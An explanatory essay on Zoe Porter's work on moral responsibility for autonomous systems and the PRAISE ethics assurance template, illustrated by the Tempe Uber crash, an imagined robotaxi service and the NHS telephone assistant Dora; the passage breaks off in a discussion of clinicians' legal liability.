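# Zoe Porter on ethical assurance and moral responsibility for AI and autonomous systems

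## Zoe Porter, safety cases and the responsibility gap

Zoe Porter is a philosopher at the University of York who works on the ethics of artificial intelligence with safety engineers, lawyers and doctors. She studies how people who want to use an AI system can argue, in a form that others can check, that using it is ethically acceptable. She also studies who is morally responsible when such a system injures someone. Both questions concern autonomous systems, which are machines, such as self-driving cars and crewless ships, that make decisions and act without direct human control at the time.

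Porter earned her doctorate at York with a philosophy thesis, *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems* (2021). While writing it, she held a research post in the Assuring Autonomy International Programme, a £12 million partnership between the university and the Lloyd's Register Foundation, a charity that funds work on engineering safety. York's Centre for Assuring Autonomy has since succeeded the programme. The university's news page described her as a Research Fellow when it published her *Reflections on AI Governance in 2023*, and *Unravelling responsibility for AI* (2025), written with seven York colleagues, lists her in the Department of Computer Science. It is an unusual department for a philosopher, but she writes much of her work with Ibrahim Habli and John McDermid, who are safety engineers there. Her co-authors also include Phillip Morgan, who teaches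 at York Law School, and Tom Lawton, an intensive care doctor in Bradford.

### How a safety case argues

Porter took the idea of a safety case from engineers. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. It is one kind of assurance case, which can argue for any property a system ought to have. Porter and her colleagues later adapted this form of argument to ethical acceptability, in a template they call PRAISE.

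The British offshore industry adopted safety cases because of the Piper Alpha disaster. On 6 July 1988 the night shift on the North Sea oil platform started a pump without knowing that a maintenance crew had removed its safety valve. Gas escaped and exploded, and 167 people died. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, reported in 1990 that the platform's system of work permits had failed, that its managers had not thought through how a major fire would develop, and that government inspections had been superficial. At the time, an operator could fit all the equipment the regulations listed without asking what might go wrong on its own platform. Cullen recommended that each operator write a safety case for each installation and submit it to the regulator. Regulations made this law in 1992, so operators themselves now had to identify their hazards and argue that their precautions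 were good enough.

Long safety cases written in prose are hard to follow, so in the 1990s engineers at York, including McDermid, developed Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a way of drawing the argument as a diagram. The main claim is in a box at the top. Arrows run down from it to the sub-claims that support it, and from those to the evidence. Notes at the side record the context and assumptions.

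One of the imagined cases in Porter's thesis, a robot that helps the residents of a care home to stand up, can serve as an example. A very small safety case for it might run:

- Top claim: the robot is acceptably safe for helping the residents of this home to stand.
- Sub-claims: the robot keeps its force and speed within limits that frail joints can bear; the robot interprets residents' cues correctly.
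- Evidence: force readings from several hundred test lifts, for the sub-claim about force; records of trials with residents whose speech is hard to make out, for the sub-claim about cues.

That evidence gives defeasible reasons for the top claim rather than a deductive proof, meaning that the reasons support the claim until some further fact undermines them. In Porter's story, a resident named Tom expresses his preferences in an unusual way while someone is mowing outside, and the combination leads the robot to wrench his shoulders and wrists. The case would fail even if every reading in the file were accurate, because nobody had tested unusual cues and loud noise together. Setting out the argument gives a reviewer the chance to notice such an omission, but it does not guarantee that anyone will look. When Charles Haddon-Cave reviewed the 2006 loss of an RAF Nimrod aircraft, which killed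 14 people, he found that those who prepared its safety case had started from the assumption that the aircraft was safe anyway.

### The crash in Tempe

A safety case addresses harm that might happen, but Porter also examines who is responsible for harm that has already happened. The best-known real case is a road death.

On the night of 18 March 2018 an Uber test car in self-driving mode hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver at the wheel, Rafaela Vasquez, was supposed to watch the road and take over if the software failed. The National Transportation Safety Board, the US accident investigator, concluded in 2019 that she had been looking at her phone.

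Philosophers since Aristotle have excused people on two grounds, compulsion and ignorance. On this view, a person is morally responsible for a result only if they could have chosen otherwise (the control condition) and could reasonably have foreseen the result (the knowledge condition).

Several of the investigation's findings bear on who had control. Vasquez had a brake and a steering wheel, and an attentive driver would probably have had time to use them. But some months before, Uber had cut the crew of its test cars from two people to one, leaving one person to watch an uneventful road for hours. The company's engineers had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking while their software was driving, and had added a one-second delay before hard braking, to avoid stops for false alarms. The engineers' power to prevent the death was at least as real as hers, though they had it months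 earlier.

Other facts bear on what each party knew or could have known. The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software then kept reclassifying her, from vehicle to bicycle to unknown object, and each time it discarded the record of her movement, so it never predicted her path well. Its design did not account for pedestrians who cross away from a crossing. Vasquez could not have known any of this from the driver's seat. The engineers may not have foreseen this exact failure either, but people do cross roads in the wrong place, and ignorance that comes from carelessness is no excuse. Uber's managers had video of their drivers at work and rarely reviewed it.

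The investigators named the driver's distraction as the probable cause. They listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and poor oversight of drivers among the contributing factors, and traced both to a weak safety culture. Prosecutors decided in 2019 they had no basis for charging the company. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She is the only person convicted over the death. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls a position like hers a moral crumple zone. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the human operator absorbs the blame for a failure of the wider system and so protects the system and its makers.

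A responsibility gap occurs when a machine causes harm and no human meets the conditions for being morally responsible for it. On the facts above, Tempe is hardly an example, though it is often cited as one. Several people at Uber arguably met both conditions, and the problem is that only one person was blamed. A real gap requires a case in which everybody took proper care.

### From Matthias to "Mind the gaps"

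Andreas Matthias, who named the gap in 2004, had such cases in mind. An ordinary machine follows its specification, so the manufacturer is responsible for the specification and the operator for using the machine as the manual directs. A machine that keeps learning after it is sold changes the rules it acts on, so neither its manufacturer nor its owner can predict it any longer. This doesn't mean that somebody was negligent, because the capacity to learn is what the customer paid for. In a passage that Porter quotes, Matthias wrote that in these cases "nobody has enough control over the machine's actions to assume the responsibility", and that blaming someone anyway would offend our sense of justice. He also thought the problem was growing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* summarises his view as being that the less people can control or intervene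 in what these technologies do, the less we can reasonably hold them responsible.

Six months after Herzberg's death, Porter and Habli presented a workshop paper with two engineers from industry, Helen Monkhouse of HORIBA MIRA and John Bragg of MBDA. *The Moral Responsibility Gap and the Increasing Autonomy of Systems* (2018) divides Matthias's gap into two parts. The causal part is a loss of control over what a system does. The epistemic part is a loss of control over how the system does it, meaning that people can no longer explain or understand how it reaches a decision. For a self-driving car, giving the vehicle the ability to overtake concerns what it does, while understanding how it will use that ability concerns how it does it. Porter and her colleagues acknowledge that the two are hard to separate.

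They then explain why conventional machines raise less of a problem. Safety engineers fix the boundary of the system, list its hazards, design safety functions in proportion to the risk and test the result. A regulator that approves the first vehicle of a type can expect the thousandth to behave the same way. Systems that learn can leave the factory with an identical design and diverge as each learns from its own surroundings, so approval of the type is no longer good evidence of how an individual machine will behave. When one of them misbehaves, engineers may be unable to tell a design error from a learning error, or a learning error from an original solution to a problem. Safeguards can also limit what a system discovers. A health care system barred from recommending exercise above a fixed threshold may never find advice that is better and safer than its designers had imagined.

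The point about diverging copies does not apply when developers freeze a trained model before release, because the thousandth car then runs the same software as the first. The opacity of the "how" remains even in a frozen model, so that half of the analysis applies more widely. The paper is cautious on the main question, arguing that autonomy "prima facie diminishes" the responsibility of engineers and users and closing with a list of questions for the safety profession.

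*Mind the gaps* (Burton, Habli, Lawton, McDermid, Morgan and Porter, 2020) places the responsibility gap between two others. A semantic gap comes before it, where engineers cannot completely specify what they intend the system to do. Porter's thesis gives three reasons: the surroundings are too complex to specify, the system itself is complex and may change, and its task used to rest on human interpretation and ethical judgement. A liability gap comes after it, where the law offers no secure route to compensation and the victim bears the loss. Including the semantic gap links the missing knowledge to a cause in engineering practice. If nobody can finish the specification, nobody can check the system against it, and some harms will surprise careful people. Including the liability gap separates two complaints that are easily confused, since a victim may receive compensation while nobody is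 morally responsible, or the reverse.

### The argument of the thesis

In her thesis, Porter addresses the hardest version of the problem, harm that nobody foresaw or was negligent in failing to foresee. She defends what she calls the Standard View, that moral responsibility for what autonomous systems do falls completely and exclusively on humans.

Porter first tests whether people really do lose control, using a distinction from the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. Regulative control is the ability to make things go otherwise. A person has guidance control when her action results from her own deliberation and responds to her reasons, even if she could not have done anything else. In one example, Jacinta is riding to the supermarket in her self-driving car when a child runs into the road. Striped shadows confuse the sensors, and the car prompts Jacinta to take over too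 late for her to do so. Her regulative control is therefore only nominal. As for guidance control, human decisions do shape the car's behaviour, since Jacinta chose to send it out and engineers decided how it should drive. But the more a system learns for itself, the less its behaviour tracks reasons that a person would recognise. In Tom's case it does not track them at all, since no carer would pull harder because of a lawnmower. Porter therefore accepts the sceptics' premise that sometimes nobody meets the control condition or the knowledge condition at the moment of harm, and she does not think such cases are rare.

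Porter denies that a responsibility gap follows from this. A drunk driver who hits a child may have little control or awareness at that moment, yet the injury is still attributable to him because he gave up control and awareness by an earlier choice. Philosophers call this tracing. Porter extends it to cases where one party acts through another. To deploy an autonomous system, she argues, is to delegate to it. In delegation, the principal starts the task off, the proxy takes the principal's place in doing it, and the principal authorises the proxy to do so. Starting something off is not enough for responsibility, since someone who organises a cricket match is not responsible when the ball knocks out a fielder. But when the principal has authorised a proxy to act in her place, the results are attributable to her as if she had acted personally.

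In their earlier 2018 paper, Porter and colleagues hold that delegating any action opens some responsibility gap, and that delegating it to an autonomous system widens the gap substantially. In the thesis, by contrast, delegation closes the gap.

Each system has several principals: the user who hands over the task, the regulators who approve the system for it, and the developers who set its limits and sign it off. To keep the number manageable, Porter counts only those who make the final decision at each level, and she acknowledges that some bear more responsibility than others.

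All of them must answer for the harm. Whether they also deserve blame depends on their answers. For Porter, a principal escapes blame only if she was not negligent, the risk assessment considered moral matters such as whether the people exposed to the danger share in the benefit, and the purpose was good enough to justify exposing them. If Jacinta took the trip out of vanity, to show off a new toy, she is partly to blame for the child's injuries, although nobody was careless. If she chose the car for its safety or to cut pollution, she may not be. Porter writes that "Gaps in blame do not entail gaps in responsibility," since principals can be blameless and still have to answer for the harm.

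Porter considers the objection that her account is unnecessary because we could just say that people are responsible for their tools. She replies that a tool-user's responsibility for a harm that no care could have foreseen would be arbitrary, since it would simply come with the role, whereas a principal deserves responsibility for having put the machine in a human's place. She also considers the objection that her standard of blame would paralyse everyone, and answers that the risks are serious and that a great many people will face them once such systems are common.

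Two difficulties remain. The first is that the drunk driver knew, when he started drinking, what sort of thing drunk drivers do, while Porter's principals know only that a learning system may do harm in some way. If that general knowledge is enough, they met a knowledge condition of sorts when they decided to delegate, and Matthias's condition is too strict. If it is not enough, responsibility is being traced to a decision that was itself made in ignorance, and it is unclear why it should stop there. The second difficulty is that the standard of blame is harsher than the one we apply to ordinary driving. If Jacinta had been driving carefully herself and hit the child, few people would ask whether her shopping justified the risk. Porter's defence is that harm from a machine is different in kind, less predictable, further from human control and perhaps more wounding to the victim, but this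 is hard to accept when the car drives better than its owner.

### Where Porter stands

Daniel Tigard denies the gap most directly in his 2021 article *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*. He argues that people who see a gap treat responsibility as a single thing that somebody either bears or nobody does. In practice, people hold someone responsible by asking for reasons, judging character or demanding redress. Each practice has its own conditions, so when one is out of place another may still be appropriate. These practices can also extend to new kinds of entity, so people can in a limited sense hold the machine itself to account by correcting it or restricting what it does. Tigard concludes that at least one form of response is always available.

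Porter shares Matthias's premise and Tigard's conclusion. She agrees with Tigard that there is more than one kind of responsibility, but she reaches the conclusion by finding human beings who must answer, so she doesn't need practices directed at machines. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, argue that the gap is a set of problems, and how much Porter settles depends on which of them one has in mind. She has a good case that someone always owes the victim an answer, but a much weaker one that someone is always culpable, which was closer to Matthias's concern. Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, argues that the real challenge is an abundance of responsibility rather than a lack of it. Porter's three levels of principals suggest the same problem, and she concedes that a long list of names may be little comfort to an injured child's mother.

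Her later statements are less bold. In the 2025 paper, Porter and her colleagues write that human actors "less obviously" meet the usual conditions, and they distinguish four senses of the word "responsible". They argue that AI systems cannot be morally responsible because such systems cannot choose not to act as they do, whereas the thesis had left room for future machines that might bear a little moral responsibility. In 2021 Porter held that a corporation cannot be morally responsible either, because only the people inside it understand anything, but in the 2025 paper she and her colleagues accept that institutions can be, in a weak sense that reduces to the agency of their members. On this view, Uber could be called morally responsible for Herzberg's death in Tempe, but anyone who said so would still have to say which people at Uber made which decisions.

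## An ethics assurance argument for a city robotaxi service

Porter also asks how to argue, before any accident, that using a system is ethically acceptable. *A Principles-Based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (Porter, Habli and colleagues, 2022) explains the PRAISE (principles-based ethics assurance) template with an imagined robotaxi service. Its driverless cars carry passengers from a city's main railway station to destinations within an area five miles wide.

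### The top claim and the principles

A PRAISE case is structured like a safety case and written in GSN, but its top claim is that using the system for its intended purpose, in its intended context, will be ethically acceptable. In notes beside the claim, the robotaxi team would specify what it covers, including the service area, how the car senses its surroundings and chooses what to do, how busy the pavements are and who lives nearby. The claim is about use rather than design because a claim about use covers both how the car is developed and how it is operated. An operator's good intentions cannot make up for unethical development, and even an impeccably engineered car can be misused.

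Porter and colleagues call the deployment of a system "ethically acceptable" if the people affected could not reasonably reject the decision to deploy it. The idea comes from the social contract tradition in philosophy, which justifies rules by the agreement that free and equal people would reach. John Rawls imagined them choosing behind a veil of ignorance, without knowing their own place in society. T. M. Scanlon lets them know who they are but supposes that they all want terms that others with the same aim could not reasonably reject. PRAISE follows Scanlon because Porter and colleagues doubt that people in a meeting can behave as if they did not know their own interests, and think it more realistic to hold them to a shared aim. Some people may still object to an ethically acceptable deployment, as long as none of them has good enough grounds to reject it.

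Four principles support the claim:

- Justice: people share the benefits, the remaining risks and the limits on their autonomy equitably, in a way that takes account of existing injustices.
- Beneficence: the system benefits the people it affects.
- Non-maleficence: the system does them no unjustified harm.
- Respect for human autonomy: people can still live and act according to their own reasons.

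The four principles come from medical ethics, and they overlap heavily with the values in the more than 80 sets of AI principles that companies and public bodies published between 2014 and 2019. Porter and her colleagues add transparency in a supporting role. It covers both how the car works and how people made decisions about it. For example, if a fleet kept failing to give way in certain places, investigators would need to know why the developers had changed the training data. Transparency isn't a core principle, because it matters only when it serves the other four and because a developer can hide its intentions by disclosing too much information.

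The principle of justice directly supports the top claim, and the other three principles support justice. This structure follows from the definition of acceptability. A resident with reasonable grounds for rejecting the robotaxis is comparing the burdens she bears with what other people gain, so a larger total benefit doesn't answer her objection. Porter and her colleagues argue that nobody has such grounds if the distribution of benefits and burdens is equitable.

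### Benefits, risks and constraints

Before judging how benefits and burdens are distributed, the team must identify them. It works through one module, or self-contained part of the argument, for each of the other three principles. Each module produces a matrix that lists groups of people and their benefits and burdens.

The beneficence module begins with the groups that might benefit: passengers, pedestrians and residents, the workers who build and run the cars, the manufacturer, the operator and the city council. For each benefit, the team identifies its kind, gathers evidence of how likely it is, and judges how much it matters to that group, perhaps by asking them. The team also plans to monitor the benefit for as long as the service runs, for example by measuring air quality if the operator promises cleaner air. Porter and colleagues quote the philosopher of risk Sven Ove Hansson, who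 wrote that "real risks cannot be traded for hypothetical benefits".

The non-maleficence module treats hazards in much the same way, with severity in place of importance. Local taxi drivers are added to the list. The hazards include physical injury, anxiety among passengers, cameras recording people in the street, and software failing to recognise kinds of pedestrian who were missing from its training data. The matrix lists residual risks, which are those that remain after the team has managed the hazards. An ordinary safety case fits inside this module because Porter and her colleagues regard safety as part of ethics.

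In the autonomy module, the team considers people close to the cars and some of the workers who make them. It checks that the service does not manipulate or deceive them, that they can give informed consent or opt out, and that the car responds to considerations they would endorse. For example, a woman travelling alone at night may not want the car to stop for a drunken stag party. Where consent is impractical, as with passers-by, trustworthy regulators may give it on people's behalf. The team also checks that people have the time, knowledge and controls they need to stop or avoid a faulty car. Jacinta's car in Porter's thesis would fail this check because it prompted her too late to act. If a robotaxi cannot cope, it may be better for it to stop safely before handing over control, so that its occupants do not become a moral crumple zone.

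### Passengers, pedestrians and taxi drivers

The robotaxi examples are enough to draft a combined matrix for three of the groups.

| Group | Benefits | Residual risks | Constraints on autonomy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passengers | Easier travel, perhaps lower fares | Injury, anxiety, loss of privacy | No control of the driving; may have to share the car | Acceptable if the constraints are not undue |
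| Pedestrians | Safer streets and cleaner air, if evidence supports them | Injury, cameras, poor detection of some groups | Regulators consent on their behalf | Needs more benefit or compensation if the gains are minimal |
| Human taxi drivers | None | Loss of work | Must share the road with the cars | Blocks deployment |

In the justice module, the team uses the matrices together. It begins by removing unacceptable combinations of roles, an idea that Porter and colleagues adapt from Hansson. No group may bear risk without benefit, or bear risk for minimal benefit without compensation, and nobody's autonomy may be unduly constrained. The drivers' row contains an unacceptable combination. Benefiting more passengers doesn't fix this, because the drivers don't receive those benefits. The operator has to improve the drivers' own position, for example by paying for retraining or offering them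 other jobs in the service. If it cannot remove the unacceptable combination, the working assumption in PRAISE is that deployment would be unacceptable.

This rule is demanding, perhaps too demanding. A new tram line can also put taxi drivers out of work, yet few people think a city must compensate them before opening one. Scanlon applied his test to general principles rather than single decisions, and passengers might reasonably reject a principle that every newcomer must compensate the competitors it displaces. The result also depends on how the team groups people. A taxi driver who lives in the district benefits from cleaner air as a resident. She would then fall under the rule about minimal benefits, which still requires compensation, but the template doesn't specify how much.

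Next, the team checks that the service does not entrench existing inequalities. Travel may become more convenient for passengers overall even though disabled passengers cannot get into the cars. Residents on low incomes may have to go further to find transport they can afford. If the team finds either problem, it may go back and change the cars, the service or the streets.

The last step is to seek agreement by reflective equilibrium, a method that Rawls used to arrive at principles of justice. Specialists from several disciplines and the affected groups, or representatives whom those groups trust, look at the adjusted matrices together. They move back and forth between their intuitive judgements about what worries them, ethical principles, and relevant facts about engineering, money and law. When these conflict, they propose changes to the service. They finish when everyone can endorse the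 result without accepting an unpalatable compromise. They might agree on condition that the council publishes air quality data and reconsiders the service if the air falls below an agreed standard, that the company guarantees passengers' privacy, and that the taxi drivers are retrained or redeployed.

### Objections to working from principles

In *The uselessness of AI ethics*, Munn (2022) argues that published AI principles are meaningless because their terms are contested, isolated because industry and engineering courses largely ignore ethics, and toothless because companies face no consequences for breaking them. Porter and colleagues reply that PRAISE defines its terms, includes trade-offs in the argument, and allows for the detailed work Munn prefers, such as checking where training data came from. On enforcement, they expect regulators to draw increasingly on ethical frameworks when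 approving systems.

The reply works best against the charge of isolation, because engineers already write assurance cases. It is weaker on meaning, because PRAISE forbids "undue" constraints on autonomy without specifying what makes a constraint undue, so people can still disagree about that word in the way Munn describes. The reply on enforcement is a prediction about regulators. Until one of them requires an ethics case, a company that would dislike the result can decline to write one.

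Casuists in medical ethics object to the four principles for a different reason. They judge a hard case by comparing it with cases whose answer is clear, and they hold that each hard case is particular and that relying on principles makes people less sensitive to what it demands. Porter and her colleagues answer that the two methods are compatible, since applying a principle takes judgement, and that PRAISE is a starting point for deliberation, not a checklist. They claim only that their principles are a promising way to achieve acceptable AI, not that they are necessary for it. A casuist could take part in the reflective equilibrium without conceding much, by arguing that displaced cab drivers are like (or unlike) the people who lost work to the tram.

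Porter and her co-authors concede that while engineers have established ways to estimate how likely a crash is and how badly it would injure people, there are no agreed measures or tolerable thresholds for anxiety, lost privacy or economic exclusion. They suggest recording this uncertainty in the matrices and considering it during deliberation. This is honest, but the evidence will be thinnest in the rows that an ordinary safety case leaves out, which are the reason for writing an ethics case.

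Porter and her colleagues also leave open who counts as a stakeholder. The list could include the people who mine minerals for the cars, make their semiconductors or label images for the training data, as well as future generations who live with the environmental effects. A narrow list keeps the work manageable, but they warn that it can become "wilful myopia". A badly paid image labeller in another country bears risks and may get very little benefit from the robotaxis, so including her could block a service that every local group accepts.

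### Whose rejection is reasonable?

The central inference in PRAISE is that if the distribution is equitable, nobody could reasonably reject the service. In practice, the participants in the discussion decide what is equitable, and Porter and colleagues see a danger that the loudest and richest will dominate. They recommend strong representation for the most vulnerable groups and an independent person, such as an ethicist, to keep the discussion on terms that everyone could accept. The ethicist would have a lot of influence, but the template does not specify who appoints her or what happens if a taxi drivers' union disagrees with her.

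Even unanimous agreement would not prove the top claim, which is about what people could reasonably reject, not what they accepted. Drivers' representatives might sign because they are tired, badly informed or afraid of getting nothing. A robotaxi company might also block a fair settlement that nobody had reasonable grounds to reject. The agreement is best treated as defeasible evidence, like the force readings for the care-home robot. It is stronger evidence when the participants had independent advice and were free to refuse, and an ethics case should record whether those conditions were met.

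Philosophers have long raised a related objection to Scanlon. If a driver may reject the service because it unfairly leaves her with nothing but losses, the unfairness seems to explain what is wrong, and her right to reject the service adds little to the explanation. PRAISE is open to this objection because the team judges fairness first and infers from it that nobody could reasonably reject the service. The definition at the top of the argument still rules out defending the service by its total benefits, but it does not give the team a separate way to check a judgement about fairness.

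Small risks of death raise a further problem, because a large robotaxi service will probably kill somebody eventually. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), Scanlon compares individuals' complaints one by one, so many small gains cannot add up to outweigh one great loss. He also held in that book that a person's complaint about a harm is no weaker because the harm was unlikely. Together, these views seem to forbid many ordinary activities. Elizabeth Ashford argued in 2003 that they would count against air travel, because crashing planes sometimes kill people on the ground, and a person who dies has a stronger complaint than anyone who has to give up flying. A pedestrian could say the same about robotaxis. The problem is less serious if the cars replace more dangerous human drivers, because rejecting the cars would then lead to deaths too.

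Other contractualists scale the complaint to the probability of harm. Johann Frick defended this approach in 2015. It is called ex ante contractualism because it considers people's prospects before anyone knows who will be unlucky. Suppose 100,000 people regularly walk in the robotaxi district and the service adds one pedestrian death every ten years. Each person's extra risk averages one in a million a year, and easier travel may well justify that, particularly if the pedestrians sometimes ride in the cars.

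But suppose half of the added risk falls on 1,000 wheelchair users, because the software detects them poorly. Their extra risk is one in 20,000 a year, fifty times the average. A matrix with a single row for pedestrians would hide this. Because PRAISE sorts people into groups and Scanlon's test protects individuals, the team would need to split any row in which the risk is uneven. Porter and her colleagues list biased detection among the hazards, so a careful team might catch the problem there. They also allow that "overriding" benefits can justify a risk. If those benefits are thousands of slightly quicker journeys, adding them together to justify the risk is the kind of reasoning Scanlon rejects.

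### Letting the project team choose the goals

Christopher Burr and David Leslie take a less prescriptive approach in *Ethical Assurance* (2021). The project team chooses its own ethical goals in consultation with stakeholders, then works in a cycle of reflection, action and justification from the first plans to the system's retirement. Their example is a hospital tool that predicts which patients will deteriorate. The team begins with health equity as its goal, then adds explainability because patients also need to understand and consent to their treatment. It makes claims about what it did at each stage, such as consulting experts about bias in the data, and supports those claims with evidence. If the team finds that the likely harms outweigh the benefits, it may decide not to build the tool.

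Burr and Leslie think a template has more legitimacy when it grows out of real cases that converge on the same structure, or out of discussion among stakeholders, than when someone prescribes it from above. Porter and colleagues describe PRAISE as a hybrid because they fix the structure in advance but let stakeholders fill it in and, if necessary, revise it. The difference would matter to the taxi drivers. Under Burr and Leslie's method, a robotaxi team that chose accessibility as its goal could write an excellent case without mentioning the drivers, unless someone at the consultation brought them up. PRAISE requires the team to look for groups that bear only risk. But if the prescribed questions miss something important, stakeholders would have had a better chance of changing them if they had joined the discussion earlier.

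A company could use either method to produce an ethics case that serves as public relations. Burr and Leslie reply that an open argument makes weak reasoning easier to spot, and that readers can challenge the choice of goals as well as the evidence. This works only if the company publishes the case and critics have time to read it. The Alan Turing Institute and the University of York now work together on the *Trustworthy and Ethical Assurance Platform*, an open-source tool that teams use to build and share cases and comment on other people's. The platform lists the PRAISE paper as further reading. Its developers acknowledge that wide consultation may take more time and staff than some organisations have.

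### Signs of success and use so far

Porter and colleagues would count PRAISE as effective if teams can complete a case with it, if it helps them find ethical problems that other methods would have missed, and if using it leads to concrete changes that make the system's effects more equitable. In the longer run, they hope that people will be more grateful for systems that have an ethics case and adopt them more widely. These are sensible tests of a practical tool, but passing them would not show that its conclusions are right. A robotaxi team could complete the case, discover the problem for wheelchair users, reduce it somewhat and still deploy a service that those users could reasonably reject.

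York has since built PRAISE into a larger method. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes an argument that is "Balanced, Integrated and Grounded", where "balanced" means that it covers safety alongside other ethical issues. Porter is not one of the paper's seven authors, but PRAISE is one of the three frameworks combined in the method, according to the University of York's *The BIG Argument* page. The other two, SACE and AMLAS, address the safety of autonomous systems in complex environments and of their machine-learning components. The method is also meant for frontier and general-purpose AI models, whose uses are much harder to list in advance than a taxi's routes.

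The University of York's *Principles-Based Ethics Assurance (PRAISE)* page offers a guidance brochure for teams that want to try the template. Driverless taxis already carry paying passengers in several American cities, but the only application on the page is to Dora, a telephone assistant for patients. Kaas, Porter and Lim (2023) tested the method on Dora in *Ethics in conversation*.

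## An ethics assurance case for Dora, an NHS telephone assistant

Ufonia, a company in Oxford, makes Dora, an automated assistant that telephones patients about three to four weeks after routine cataract surgery. Dora asks about redness, pain, vision problems, floaters and flashing lights, then recommends either discharge or a review by a clinician. Patients need only an ordinary phone, which helps because many are over 70. By 2023, twelve NHS trusts, the organisations that run hospitals, had commissioned Dora.

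### The evidence for Dora

When Kaas and colleagues wrote their ethics case, the main evidence was a comparison with an ophthalmologist who could not see Dora's decisions. Dora flagged 94% of the patients the ophthalmologist wanted to review (its sensitivity) and cleared 86% of those they would have discharged (its specificity). The evidence also included a review of 1,015 consecutive calls from ordinary hospital use, in which 742 patients completed the call. Of these, 445 (60%) no longer needed an appointment, which is 44% of everyone Dora rang.

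A later paper, *Accuracy and safety of an autonomous artificial intelligence clinical assistant conducting telemedicine* (Meinert, Milne-Ives and colleagues, 2024), appears to report the full trial behind the accuracy figures. The trial covered 202 patients in London and Oxford, and Dora completed 195 of the calls without human help. Dora would have discharged four of the 64 patients whom the supervising ophthalmologists wanted to review, but when a clinician called the four back, none needed further review. However, nobody in the trial had a detached retina or a serious infection inside the eye, so the results cannot show that Dora would catch either. The researchers also excluded people with hearing or cognitive difficulties and people who did not speak fluent English.

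The estimated saving in staff costs was £35.18 per patient, compared with face-to-face appointments at the London hospital. This figure excludes the cost of Dora itself. The Oxford hospital did not routinely see such patients again after surgery, so it had no routine appointments for Dora to replace. Another weakness is that both ophthalmologists whose decisions served as the standard held posts at Ufonia, although they made those decisions without seeing Dora's.

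### Four workshops

The same two ophthalmologists, Ernest Lim and Aisling Higham, joined Kaas, Porter, Habli and a third Ufonia employee, Sarah Khavandi, to apply PRAISE to Dora. Nobody had used the template on a real system before. The team held four workshops, each on different modules, and used the template's detailed claims as an agenda. In the discussion of transparency, they looked for the assumptions behind their earlier claims, such as that a more consistent service makes patients healthier, and gathered evidence where they could.

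| Group | Benefits | Risks | Limits on autonomy | Possible unfairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | Consistent follow-up, convenience, no travel costs | Missed complications, biased speech processing, data leaks, trouble expressing themselves | They adapt how they speak; they consent only by staying on the line | Worse care for people who speak little English, have complex needs or dislike the telephone |
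| Frontline clinicians | Less repetitive work, more time for skilled work | Less practice for trainees, only hard cases left, unclear liability | They cannot individually consent; they have little power to intervene once calls begin | Blame for a system they did not choose |
| Healthcare providers | Lower costs, more capacity, better reputation | Unnecessary referrals, incompatible IT, legal and financial risks | Outside the module's scope | None identified |
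| Ufonia | Profit and reputation | Unsettled regulation, financial loss, complaints, security failures | Outside the module's scope | None identified |

Some of these benefits had good support. In a survey of patients, for example, 56% gave Dora 9 or 10 out of 10 when asked how likely they were to recommend it. Even patients who cannot use Dora may benefit, because it frees appointments. In one cataract service, the average time to follow-up fell from six weeks to a target of three to four.

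The team found no group that clearly bore only risks, assuming that the limits on autonomy were not "undue", but they still proposed changes. Patients could choose a call from a person, or have a number to ring with concerns. Hospitals or Ufonia could reinvest some of their gains in staff and infrastructure. For clinicians, the team suggested clearer rules about responsibility, more training opportunities and a campaign for clearer legislation.

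### Why clinicians stood out

The main finding was that the risks to frontline clinicians had received less scrutiny than those to patients, providers and Ufonia. Ufonia had analysed how Dora might fail and harm patients, and NHS standards require manufacturers and hospitals to manage such risks. But methods designed to protect patients don't prompt anyone to ask whether a trainee will learn less or a doctor will take the blame. PRAISE prompts these questions because its matrices require a separate entry for each affected group.

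The benefits to clinicians were also uncertain. When Dora takes over routine calls, a clinician gains only if the hospital lets her spend the freed time on something worthwhile. If the hospital fills that time with difficult patients, she may burn out sooner. Clinicians would then resemble the taxi drivers in the robotaxi example, and under PRAISE the hospital could not deploy Dora until it improved the clinicians' position.

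Kaas and colleagues point out that NHS clinicians already follow many protocols that other people choose, so their inability to refuse Dora may not be an undue constraint. They are right to leave the question open, because a common constraint can still be unfair. This one is harder to defend when the same clinician may have to answer for the result. In Porter's thesis, people answer for an autonomous system because they authorised it to act in their place. The hospital authorised Dora, and the clinician on duty may have had no say.

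### Eighty calls at once

Dora can telephone all 80 patients on a clinic list at the same time. A clinician who wanted to be able to interrupt any of those calls would have to listen to them, and she can listen to only one at a time. Calls in the trial averaged 7 minutes 25 seconds, so listening to all 80 in turn would take almost ten hours, and the hospital would lose most of the benefit of automating them.

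She could instead read Dora's reports afterwards and overrule its recommendations. But a report contains only Dora's interpretation of the patient's answers. Most disagreements in the trial came from transcription errors or misinterpreted answers, particularly mixed answers such as "no, yes". If Dora recorded that as a plain "no", a clinician reading the report would have no reason to doubt it.

At the trial's rate, a list of 80 would include one or two patients whom Dora discharged but an ophthalmologist would have reviewed. The trial had four such patients, and none turned out to need further review, so ten hours of listening to calls would be a poor way to find them. Letting clinicians remove unsuitable patients from the list, letting patients ask for a person, and checking a sample of recordings would take less time. These measures would keep most of the saving, but they would not give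 the clinician control over the particular call that goes wrong. A hospital that accepts this trade-off should not hold the clinician responsible for that call.

### Who the patient can sue

The law may hold her responsible anyway. *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence* (Lawton, Morgan and colleagues, 2024), which Porter co-wrote, argues that clinicians may absorb legal liability for an AI system's errors as a heat sink absorbs heat from a machine. A liability sink is the legal counterpart of a moral crumple zone.

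Suppose Dora wrongly clears a patient, a clinician approves the discharge, and the patient loses sight in one eye. The patient's easiest option is to claim against the clinician for negligence. Such claims are familiar and need less evidence than a claim against anyone further up the chain. If the claim succeeds, the clinician's employer must pay under a rule called vicarious liability, so the patient can expect to receive the money. But the court must first find the clinician at fault.

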